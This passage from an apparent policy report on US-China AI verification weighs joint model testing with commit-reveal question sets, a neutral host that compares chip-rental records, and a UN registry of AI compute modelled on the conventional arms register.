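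This design avoids most of the dangers that Bucknall and colleagues describe, but it leaves out the best American models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their leading models, and they are unlikely to give a Chinese state institute the versions with weaker safeguards that CAISI receives. CAICT could test the versions that American customers can buy, but only CAISI could still measure what the models can do without their safeguards.

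Questions also stop being secret once they are shared. Each laboratory could write half of the test and publish a digital fingerprint of its questions before the other chose the models. Each would reveal its questions afterwards so that anyone could check them against the fingerprint, and neither could change its half after seeing the results. Both sides would have to write new questions for every round, which is expensive.

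Under one proposal, a third country would host the dataset. Both governments would send their records to the host, whose staff would compare them and publish only totals. The host could catch errors that neither side would see alone. If an American cloud company reported renting 30,000 chips to a Chinese customer and the customer reported 20,000, the staff could ask both about the difference without telling either government where the chips were.

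Few countries have both the skills for this work and no stake in its results. Singapore helped lead the network's pilot test and trades heavily with both powers, but some of the chips in dispute passed through Singaporean companies. Epoch AI cites reports that Megaspeed, a cloud provider based there, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. No court has established that the missing chips went to China. Japan has a security treaty with the United States and hosts B200 chips that Tencent rents. Switzerland may be a better choice, but any neutral host would still have to protect its computers from two of the world's best intelligence services.

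The rivals might also refuse to send the records. CAICT notes that countries now tend to cooperate on data only if the data stays within their borders. The host's staff could instead visit each country, check the records there, as auditors do, and take away only the totals. This would protect the records better, but it would let either government end the checks by refusing visas.

**A UN registry.** Any government could report its AI compute to the UN, which would publish the entries side by side. The UN has run a similar register for conventional weapons since the early 1990s. Exporters and importers report the same deals separately, so a deal missing from one country's report may appear in another's. China stopped reporting for several years after the United States listed US arms sales to Taiwan.

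An AI registry would run into the same dispute, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and has its own data centres. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) excludes Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau from its calculation of China's computing power. A registry could list "economies" instead of countries, as the trade forum APEC does so that Taiwan can take part. Beijing accepts that wording in APEC but might not accept it at the UN.

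American opposition is a bigger obstacle. Washington voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, which does not even collect data, and would probably refuse to send the UN a list of American data centres. But a registry could be useful without American or Chinese participation. Malaysia, Japan and other hosts could report the chips on their territory and the nationality of the main customers. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. An honest entry from Malaysia would therefore narrow the estimate.
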